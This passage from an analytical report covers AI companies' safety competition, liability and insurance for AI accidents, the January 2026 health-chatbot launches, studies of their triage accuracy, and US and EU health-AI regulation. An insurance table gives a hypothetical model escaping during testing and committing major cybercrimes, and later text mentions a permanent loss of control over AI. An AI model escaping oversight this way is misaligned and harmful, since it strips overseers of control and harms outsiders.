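Anthropic hopes that careful companies can also raise their rivals' standards, which it calls a "race to the top". A company that adopts a safeguard shows that it is practical. Customers, employees and governments can then ask other companies why they haven't done the same. After Anthropic published the first safety framework, OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause.

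Companies can copy the appearance of a rival's safeguard more easily than its substance. For example, OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on access for outside evaluators, but Apollo then complained about the limits on that access. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards applies only when the cost is similar. Competition is therefore most likely to improve safety through measures that outsiders can check and that do not delay a release by much. It can also weaken safety, since a leader that drops a commitment gives its followers an excuse to drop theirs.

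### Who pays when outsiders are harmed?

Trout sorts accidents by whether they harm customers or other people, and by their size. The examples below follow his.

| | Customers are harmed | Other people are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from an AI model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text |
| Rare, with losses above $100 million | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down many systems | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

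Market pressure is strongest for the accidents in the top left, which customers can notice and consider when they next buy. It is weaker for rare disasters, even when customers are the victims, because a product may look safe for years before it fails. When other people are the victims, customers have little reason to pay for protection. The Hugging Face hack was close to the example in the bottom right, though smaller.

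Liability can make developers pay for harm that customers ignore. Tsoy finds that moving part of an existing liability from firms to their AI provider doesn't change safety investment, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. Making companies pay for harm that nobody paid for before does raise investment, as long as safety training can reduce that harm. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business smaller and can even reduce investment.

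Liability also deters less when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a company with $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve the risk and prevent $500 million of expected damage a year. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by just $50 million a year, and the company has no financial reason to pay for it. Trout cites two studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this problem, and one also found that compulsory insurance can help.

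If the company in the example had to buy full insurance, a premium based on the expected damage would be about $1 billion a year. The precaution would be worth buying, because it would cut the premium by $500 million. But the insurer would have to be able to pay $100 billion and to check that the company had taken the precaution. Otherwise, insurance could make the company less careful, because someone else would pay for its accidents.

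Insurers can limit this risk by inspecting companies, making them pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Some also pay for research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers, for example, jointly support an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But insurers also compete with each other, and some have underpriced risks to win market share or helped clients avoid liability by hiding information.

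Trout therefore doubts that ordinary insurance would do much about AI catastrophes, which standard policies usually exclude. He proposes requiring the few largest developers to buy cover for such catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since the risk would stay within the company. Trout has a professional interest in the idea because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but he also concedes that the market will not solve the problem on its own. Even compulsory insurance might not help after a permanent loss of control over AI, because there might be no working insurer left to pay claims or court left to enforce them.

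## The competition to sell generative AI in health

Health is one of the most popular uses of chatbots, so a developer that hesitates leaves a very large group of users to its rivals. This gives developers a reason to move quickly even in medicine, where buyers' fear of mistakes is most likely to make them careful. In January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released health products within seven days of each other. Independent researchers published a test of the first, ChatGPT Health, almost seven weeks after its launch.

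### Seven days in January

OpenAI was first, launching ChatGPT Health on 7 January as a separate area of ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and wellness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it could explain test results and help users prepare for appointments or weigh up insurance options. The company b.well supplied records from US healthcare providers, and users could add data from Apple Health, the diet app MyFitnessPal and other apps. OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on these conversations. At launch, the service had a waiting list and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain.

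*Emerging shadow health systems*, a European analysis of health chatbots, points out that ChatGPT Health used the same underlying model as ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore offering patients a chatbot connected to their own data more than one with better medical knowledge.

On 8 January OpenAI (2026) announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals. Staff can use it to search medical research, check their hospital's policies, and draft discharge summaries or requests to insurers. OpenAI named eight hospital groups that were already introducing it.

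Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare, for hospitals, insurers and patients. According to Femtech Insider, it connects to the US government's database of what Medicare covers, the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and a register of medical providers. With these connections, Claude can help staff prepare a request for an insurer's approval or check a bill. Patients can ask Claude about their own records through HealthEx, a start-up.

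On 13 January 2026, Google announced MedGemma 1.5, an open-weight model for developers that interprets CT and MRI scans, X-rays and microscope slides (Golden and Mahvar, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*). It has only 4 billion parameters, so it can run on a hospital's own computers and patients' data need not leave the building, according to heise online's *AI Models for Medicine*. Google charges nothing for the model but can earn money from developers who run their finished products on its cloud.

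| Product | Patient data | Limits the developer stated | Evidence at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Medical records, Apple Health, wellness apps | Not for diagnosis or treatment | OpenAI's own benchmark and feedback from more than 260 doctors |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Whatever the hospital's staff enter | Clinicians stay in charge | The same benchmark and a study in Kenyan clinics |
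| Claude for Healthcare | Records through HealthEx, hospital and insurance files | Refers users to health professionals | Benchmarks of medical tasks |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Scans, slides and documents | A starting point for developers | Google's internal accuracy tests |

None of the four came with evidence that patients' health had improved. Google fairly described its model as a starting point. In the company's internal tests, accuracy in general image interpretation had risen from 59% to 62%, and more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

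That month OpenAI also bought Torch, a start-up whose app gathered a person's health records in one place. The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires Torch to build a "medical memory for AI"* gives a reported price of about $100 million, of which $40 million was in shares meant to keep the staff from leaving. Torch had four employees, so the price was up to $25 million a person. Its app already ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI was evidently paying for skill in assembling records.

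The industry's calendar partly explains why the launches look like a chain of reactions. Anthropic timed its announcement to the start of the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference, an annual meeting of the industry and its investors, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026). No company could have built these products in the four days after OpenAI's first announcement, though rivalry may well have made each company want to be ready by the conference. Rivalry did not force OpenAI to keep to its own timetable, however. In January OpenAI expected to open ChatGPT Health to all users within weeks, but it waited until 23 July, and then opened it only to adults in the United States.

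### Hundreds of millions of questions

In January OpenAI estimated that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July the figure was 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*. OpenAI was still using the January figure in mid-June, so it is unclear when the 30% increase happened. Microsoft's Bing search engine and Copilot chatbot receive more than 50 million health-related sessions a day, according to *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*.

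Health records also make it harder for customers to leave. A user who has connected several hospitals' records and corrected the list of medicines would have to repeat that work with another chatbot. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*, described the product as a push to become a hub for personal health data.

OpenAI soon changed the product to make that data useful. In January it promised that information from the health area would never flow into a user's other chats. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside that area. Since July ChatGPT has been able to use connected records in any conversation. It asks permission each time by default, but users can choose to always allow access. The new design is more convenient and can make advice safer, for example when ChatGPT takes an allergy into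 account in suggesting a recipe. It also removes a barrier that OpenAI had presented as a protection six months earlier.

Hospitals and insurers are attractive customers for AI companies because they have budgets for administrative work. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* describes Anthropic as promising to make health systems and insurers more efficient. OpenAI is also trying to win over clinicians directly. It later released ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to verified doctors, pharmacists and some nurses in the United States. A hospital whose doctors already use one company's chatbot every day may find it easier to buy that company's paid version.

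### Start-ups and record companies

OpenAI supplies several companies that it now competes with. Abridge and Ambience, which make software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, both build on its models. OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, also drafts clinical documents. A hospital may still prefer a specialist product that fits its routines, but that product's maker pays OpenAI for each use, a charge OpenAI does not face.

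These start-ups have some protection because they can often switch models. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, designed its AI tool to work with any general model. It chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians ignore advice that arrives after they have made a decision.

The software that holds the records is harder to replace. The first version of Penda's tool required clinicians to click a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's supplier of record software then helped build a version that checks each visit automatically. A company that controls the record system can therefore decide whose advice appears during a visit. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, announced its own AI assistants in August 2025, including a note-writing tool built with Microsoft. It therefore competes with outside developers while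 also controlling their access to its record systems.

Smaller consumer apps may lose direct contact with their users. ChatGPT Health launched with separate connections to MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers and Peloton. OpenAI's July instructions list Apple Health, hospital records and two medical companies as sources, and tell people who use other fitness or nutrition apps to share their data through Apple Health, which may not transfer some of the scores those apps calculate. Rock Health's *When care begins at the chat box* warns that hospitals and drug companies also need a plan for reaching patients who turn to a chatbot first.

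### A benchmark written by the developer

OpenAI's main evidence for the safety of its health advice is HealthBench, a benchmark it published in 2025 with 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the answers, almost ten per conversation. An answer might gain points for sending a patient with chest pain to hospital, or lose points for naming the wrong dose. OpenAI uses one of its own models, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria an answer meets. The model's judgments matched those of doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

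This is a better test than a multiple-choice exam, and other researchers can run it. But OpenAI designs the test, trains the models that take it and supplies the model that marks their answers. A checklist may also favour long answers, because they can cover more of the listed points.

Its successor, *HealthBench Professional*, covers the work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. OpenAI deliberately included tasks that its own best models found difficult, which makes it harder for the company to overstate their performance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 still beat doctors who had unlimited time and access to the web. Neither benchmark can measure whether a worried person would describe the right symptoms, or what that person would do with the answer.

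### Does it recognise an emergency?

The first independent test of ChatGPT Health examined triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 short case descriptions for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

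In clear emergencies, the AI tool chose too low a level of urgency in 33 of 64 answers (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also sent patients to a doctor unnecessarily in 65% of answers about minor complaints. A relative's reassurance made it change its advice more often in borderline cases, where just over half of all changes were towards less urgent care.

The widely reported figure of 52% comes from only four of the case descriptions, two of a severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with stroke, meningitis and two other well-known emergencies, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 answers. It seems to have had trouble with patients who were still fairly stable but could soon get much worse.

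Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed how they put the question and how the model had to answer. On the four emergency descriptions, the results were:

| How the case was put | How the model answered | Answers rated below emergency level |
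|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | In its own words | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | In its own words | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |

When models answered a patient's message in their own words, every answer scored as not urgent enough still advised care within 24 to 48 hours, usually the same day. Many also told the patient to go to an emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. A doctor who reviewed a sample did not agree that the asthma cases clearly required emergency care. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real patients. But conditional advice is safe only if the patient does the check and acts on the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they recommend experiments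 in which models can ask questions and receive scripted replies.

Their criticism also does not affect another of the Mount Sinai findings. ChatGPT is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone describes suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 case descriptions. One patient was in the same danger in every version of the case, yet the banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, so users cannot learn when to rely on it.

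OpenAI has since replaced the models. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of respiratory questions from November 2026, supports a more favourable view of OpenAI's newer models, though it uses different cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 answers on high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1, but few patients will see such differences.

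Even a low rate matters at this scale. Suppose one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users described an emergency, and it underestimated 8% of these:

300,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.08 = 24,000 people a week

The share of emergencies is a guess, and some of these people would have gone to hospital anyway, while others would have waited too long even without a chatbot. Users also can't easily spot the bad answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency. But they gave the same rating in nearly 96% of all their rated answers, so a user could learn almost nothing from it.

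### People who use the advice

A chatbot capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having certain symptoms, name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three AI models or whatever they normally would, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

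On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models named one in less than 35% of cases. They did worse than the control group at this, and no better at choosing what to do.

The researchers found that both users and models made mistakes. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but usually alongside wrong suggestions, and users often picked a wrong one. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

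The study used older models, including GPT-4o, and participants who were not ill. Newer models may ask better questions, and sick people may describe their symptoms more carefully. But scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with a model, so a developer cannot assume from a higher benchmark score that the problem is solved.

Google has tested one possible remedy. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before reaching a final list of possible diagnoses. Those four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. They were about equally accurate whether they asked the standard questions doctors learn or chose their own.

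For 517 participants who had also received a diagnosis from a health professional, doctors compared the chatbot's lists with those of other doctors. The chatbot's lists were more accurate, with about 2.6 times the odds of including the right diagnosis in the first five. However, the doctors who wrote the other lists could only read the conversation, not examine the patient or ask their own questions. The study also had no group without AI and did not test whether participants made better decisions. It does suggest that developers can reduce one of the failures that Bean and colleagues found. But an interview takes longer than an instant answer, and a company competing for users may worry that they will lose patience.

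### Google's search summaries

People can get AI health advice without choosing to use a chatbot. Google places AI-written summaries above its search results, and in early January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of them gave dangerous health information. One included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food, which they often need to keep up their weight. Another listed normal ranges for liver blood tests but omitted that these vary between patients, so someone with serious liver disease might wrongly feel reassured.

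About a week later, Google removed the summaries for some searches on liver tests, but the newspaper found that slightly different wording could still produce one. Google disputed much of the criticism and said that the summaries mostly drew on reputable websites. A company can quickly withdraw a bad answer once someone reports it, but correcting answers one search at a time is a weak solution because patients ask the same question in many ways.

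The medical journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes similar failures in chatbots. In a test of four, including Claude and Gemini, some answers recommended water for infants, which is unsafe for young babies, and some left out emergency warnings about miscarriage. These examples show possible dangers but not how common they are.

### A tool that helped clinicians

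The best evidence for a benefit comes from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Penda's tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if all is well, yellow for a possible concern, and red for a serious problem that the clinician must look at before continuing. Most patients at Penda's clinics see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship.

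*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision-support tool. Clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI, whose staff were among the researchers, cited the study when it launched its hospital product. The doctors who counted the errors relied on written records, so a tool that improves the notes can make the care look better than it was.

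A more rigorous trial at the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned nearly the same tool to about half of 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result was not statistically significant, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

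The tool clearly improved the notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. Reviewers considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases, and the reviewers judged most of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Some of the possible benefit may therefore have been lost between advice and treatment, much as it was among the public in Bean and colleagues' study. The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

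The trial appeared in June 2026, more than five months after OpenAI used the earlier study to promote its product. A hospital that bought the product in January saw the encouraging result on errors but not the trial's inconclusive result on patients' health.

### Six months or five years

Breast cancer screening shows how long a stronger test can take. In April 2021, researchers in Sweden began enrolling women in a randomised trial of AI that helps radiologists read mammograms. About 106,000 took part. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the same month as the health launches. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.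 Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

This trial took nearly five years, whereas ChatGPT Health went from a waiting list to general release in the United States in 28 weeks. But the Swedish software is not generative AI. It examines one kind of image for signs of one disease, and researchers can check its results against the cancers that doctors later find. They had to wait about two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A chatbot answers almost any question and may run on a new model every few months, so the version tested in a five-year trial would no longer be in use when the trial ended.

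Developers could still test much more than they do. Many mistakes in advice about urgent symptoms become apparent within days. The Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks, and its results came out 14 months after it began. A company with a waiting list can also run a randomised test fairly easily, by choosing at random who gets access first and comparing them with those still waiting. The main obstacle is that a rival can sign up users during the test, unless every developer has to run one.

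### People without a doctor

Delay can harm patients too. *Solidarity or Segregation?* discusses health inequality in the United States and cites OpenAI figures showing that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, and that people in rural American communities send about 600,000 health-related messages a week. For someone who cannot see a doctor until Monday, or cannot afford one, a chatbot may be better than guessing, even if a doctor would be better.

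The new features are least useful to people who rarely see a doctor, because they have few records or recent test results to share. ChatGPT Health can connect only to records from American providers. In the Mount Sinai test, adding laboratory results and other measurements raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, though it did not help in the emergency cases. Unnecessary advice to see a doctor also costs more for patients who have no insurance or must travel far. Good follow-up questions could make up for some of the missing data at no cost to the patient.

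Free access reduces some of the inequality. OpenAI offers its health features to free users but reserves GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model for health at the July launch, for subscribers. The company says the free model matched its earlier frontier models on its hardest health tests. A small open-weight model such as MedGemma can also serve a clinic that cannot send data abroad, if someone there has the skill to adapt and test it.

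In poorer countries, helping the clinicians who already see patients may do more good than replacing them. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. Penda's tool cost about four cents a patient, so even a small reduction in treatment failure would be cheap. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, which is the Kenyan trial's uncertain central estimate, the AI would cost about $8 for each one prevented:

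(1,000 × $0.04) ÷ 5 = $8

That leaves out the cost of building the tool, training staff and maintaining the record system. The tool also does nothing for people who never reach a clinic. For them, a chatbot should be compared with whatever they would otherwise use. In the Oxford study, which made this comparison, the chatbots gave no advantage. Researchers would need to repeat it with current models, and with people who are actually ill, to find out whether this has changed.

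## Health regulation and ethics under competitive pressure

OpenAI did not have to convince regulators that ChatGPT Health was safe and effective before opening it to the public, as a drug company must before selling a new medicine. American and European laws regulate health software mainly by the purpose its maker declares, so a developer that describes its chatbot as a source of information can reach patients much sooner than one that says its chatbot diagnoses disease. Competition makes that head start more valuable. In 2026, both the United States and the European Union (EU) loosened or postponed some of their rules.

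### What makes software a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. US law defines a device partly as a machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, treatment or prevention. The maker's intention therefore matters as well as what the product can do. For example, a thermometer is a medical device if it is intended for checking a child's fever, but not if it is intended for checking roast meat.

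In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing it.
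- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed how it applies these conditions. Software that gives a clinician one specific recommendation rather than several options still counts as a device, but the FDA no longer plans to enforce device rules for it if only one recommendation is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The examples in the table come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a briefing for companies.

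| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a clinician that a cancer patient fits the approved use of a drug | Not a device, if the clinician can check the basis | Meets the conditions |
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a clinician | Device rules not enforced | Gives a single answer, but an appropriate one |
| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated device | The clinician has too little time to check |
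| Plans dementia treatment partly from a brain scan | Regulated device | Analyses a medical image |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient | Regulated device | Advises a patient, who may have to act at once |

By the same logic, a company that turned Google's MedGemma into a product for diagnosing disease from scans would be making a regulated device. A chatbot for doctors could be exempt. At the briefing, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that a large language model may qualify for the exemption if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations. Such a review may be difficult, because a model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

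### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's text, confirms that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. ChatGPT Health is for patients, so OpenAI cannot rely on the exemption. Instead, OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If the FDA accepts this description, the product has no medical purpose in the legal sense, and the four conditions do not apply.

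Legal commentators disagree about how much such a disclaimer protects a company. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion article by two students, points out that the FDA can also infer a maker's intention from a product's design and actual use. The students argue that OpenAI knows people will use the chatbot to avoid seeing a doctor and has not built in adequate safeguards against this. But according to the law firm Mintz (2023), knowing about an unapproved medical use is generally not enough to establish intent, and the company must also promote or encourage that use.

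OpenAI arguably encourages people to use its models for medical questions, beyond knowing that they do. It invites users to connect their medical records and advertises that its models have become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Recognising that need is hard to separate from assessing symptoms. Explaining a test result or listing questions for an appointment, however, is not clearly diagnosis. Law360 reports that courts have not yet dealt extensively with this distinction.

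The FDA has shown little interest in testing software that provides information. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said of products "like ChatGPT or Google" that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to MeriTalk. He wanted to promote them while guarding against major safety concerns.

A second FDA guidance from January 2026 covers low-risk wellness products, such as watches that track exercise. The FDA doesn't regulate these unless the maker suggests a medical use. Makary said the main limit was on claims that a product is "medical grade", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. ChatGPT Health's advice on diet and exercise fits the wellness category fairly well, but its explanation of a worrying biopsy result would not.

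In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI "in a regulated way". Hundreds of millions of people were already asking chatbots about their health.

### When a patient shares a medical record

US privacy law also treats hospitals and consumer chatbots differently. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits how hospitals, doctors and insurers may use and share a patient's records. It typically does not apply to consumer products such as ChatGPT Health, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. A hospital blood test result can therefore lose HIPAA's protection when the patient sends it to ChatGPT Health. The hospital can enter the same result into ChatGPT for Healthcare in a way that complies with HIPAA, so OpenAI might hold the result under two sets of rules.

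Some privacy laws still apply to the consumer version. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish companies that break their privacy promises, and its rules require many health apps to report data breaches. In 2023 GoodRx, a drug-discount company, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others without permission. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that state laws, including Washington's My Health My Data Act, may also apply.

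OpenAI promises to encrypt health conversations and not to train its foundation models on them. These promises are useful, but they rest largely on the company's own terms, and a court could still order it to hand over the data. OpenAI can also redesign the product, as it did in July 2026 when it let chats outside the separate health area use connected records.

### The same product in Europe

Whether a product counts as a medical device under EU law also depends on the purpose its maker intends. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that a general tool such as ChatGPT does not become a medical device just because other people use it medically. Most AI medical devices count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, so their makers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, reduce bias and keep detailed documentation. *Emerging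 shadow health systems* warns that a chatbot maker that successfully disclaims a medical purpose can avoid both these duties and those under medical-device law.

Such a chatbot would still have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models would apply. Neither obligation requires proof that its medical advice is sound. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* describes how a conversation can move within minutes from explaining a pathology term to recommending an operation. European law classifies the product by its declared purpose, even though the danger to the patient depends on the conversation.

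*Emerging shadow health systems* proposes that the EU presume that software has a medical purpose if it uses clinical records to give personal health guidance, unless the developer can show otherwise. This would cover ChatGPT Health without classifying every general chatbot as a medical device.

Privacy protection is broader in Europe than in the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to technology companies as well as hospitals, and gives health data extra protection whoever receives it. OpenAI excluded European users from ChatGPT Health at launch, perhaps because it expected legal difficulties. But Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms, so the exclusion does more to protect their health records than to protect them from bad advice.

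In 2026 the EU also gave developers more time to meet the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the June vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments had taken effect by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
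|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those that rank emergency patients by urgency | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

During the delay, medical-device law still requires makers to evaluate their products clinically. The delay affects the extra duties specific to AI, and medical devices might yet be exempted from some of those. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department to remove medical devices from the high-risk framework. That proposal was still under negotiation when the delay was being agreed.

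### The reasons officials gave

Makary announced that the FDA's January guidances would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", without mentioning foreign rivals. In March he told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the FDA's older approach was "stifling innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made the January changes without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes that were more than minor.

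The FDA is also working with the Medicare agency on a programme called TEMPO, which lets some digital health products reach patients before they meet the usual FDA requirements. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary at the time, wanted to make sure officials were not "standing in the way of anything", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*. He was arguing for speed, but not explicitly for beating another country.

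In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, openly invoked national competition, saying "the United States must lead" in developing and using AI safely (FDA, 2026). The agency's discussion paper asked, among other things, whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards, but it did not loosen any rule.

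The FDA's discussion paper also left open which functions count as medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could take months or years. A developer that wants certainty may therefore prefer to keep describing its product as informational.

The European Parliament's reason for its delay was more practical. It wanted to ensure that "the necessary standards and support measures are in place", and its summary doesn't mention competitiveness. But when the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it promised that simpler digital rules would save businesses money and "boost innovation". Both reasons could be genuine, because companies struggle to show that they comply with a law before its technical standards are finished, and they also benefit from waiting.

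### Stricter rules for AI therapy

Some American states have tightened their rules, especially for chatbots that act like therapists. Utah's law, in force since May 2025, requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising and the sale of users' personal information. Nevada banned companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning the use of AI to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work.

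In November 2025, the FDA's outside advisers considered a hypothetical AI therapist for people with major depression. They hesitated to recommend it for children or people at risk of suicide without a clinician's oversight, RAPS reports.

Opponents of regulating mental health chatbots as medical devices argue that most of them offer general coping skills and do not treat any particular illness. Reason (2025) therefore considers the cost of such regulation unjustified. This argument is reasonable for an app that teaches breathing exercises, but less convincing for a chatbot that holds long conversations with a suicidal user, however the company advertises it.

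Some of the state laws share a weakness with device law. They apply mainly to products that companies offer as therapy, but a general chatbot may have the same conversation without being offered as therapy. President Trump's campaign against state AI laws has also made their future less certain.

### Consent and fairness

Meaningful consent requires patients to understand what will happen to their data and to be free to refuse. Van Kessel, Carter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* that AI can weaken free choice by nudging people towards a decision, even when it gives them complete information. Competition could encourage such nudges, because each request for permission interrupts the user and a company that asks less often can offer a smoother product. Medical records also contain family histories, so a patient who shares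 their record may reveal a parent's or sister's illness without that person's consent.

Fairness requires developers to test whether a product works equally well for different patients, but even regulated products often come with little evidence of this. Van Kessel and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA had allowed on the market. There was published data on the race or ethnicity of study participants for only 3.6% of the devices, or about 25, and on income or social class for 1%. Most of these devices do not use generative AI, but developers of chatbots outside device law have even less obligation to publish such figures.

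Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers often record only one answer to each question. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice to a particular group of patients one time in ten. The chance that a test misses the problem is 90% if researchers ask once, but much lower if they ask 20 times:

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

Repeating the question for patients of different ages, languages and incomes takes more computing power and more of doctors' time. A developer in a hurry can save both by reporting one average score.

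### Who answers for harm?

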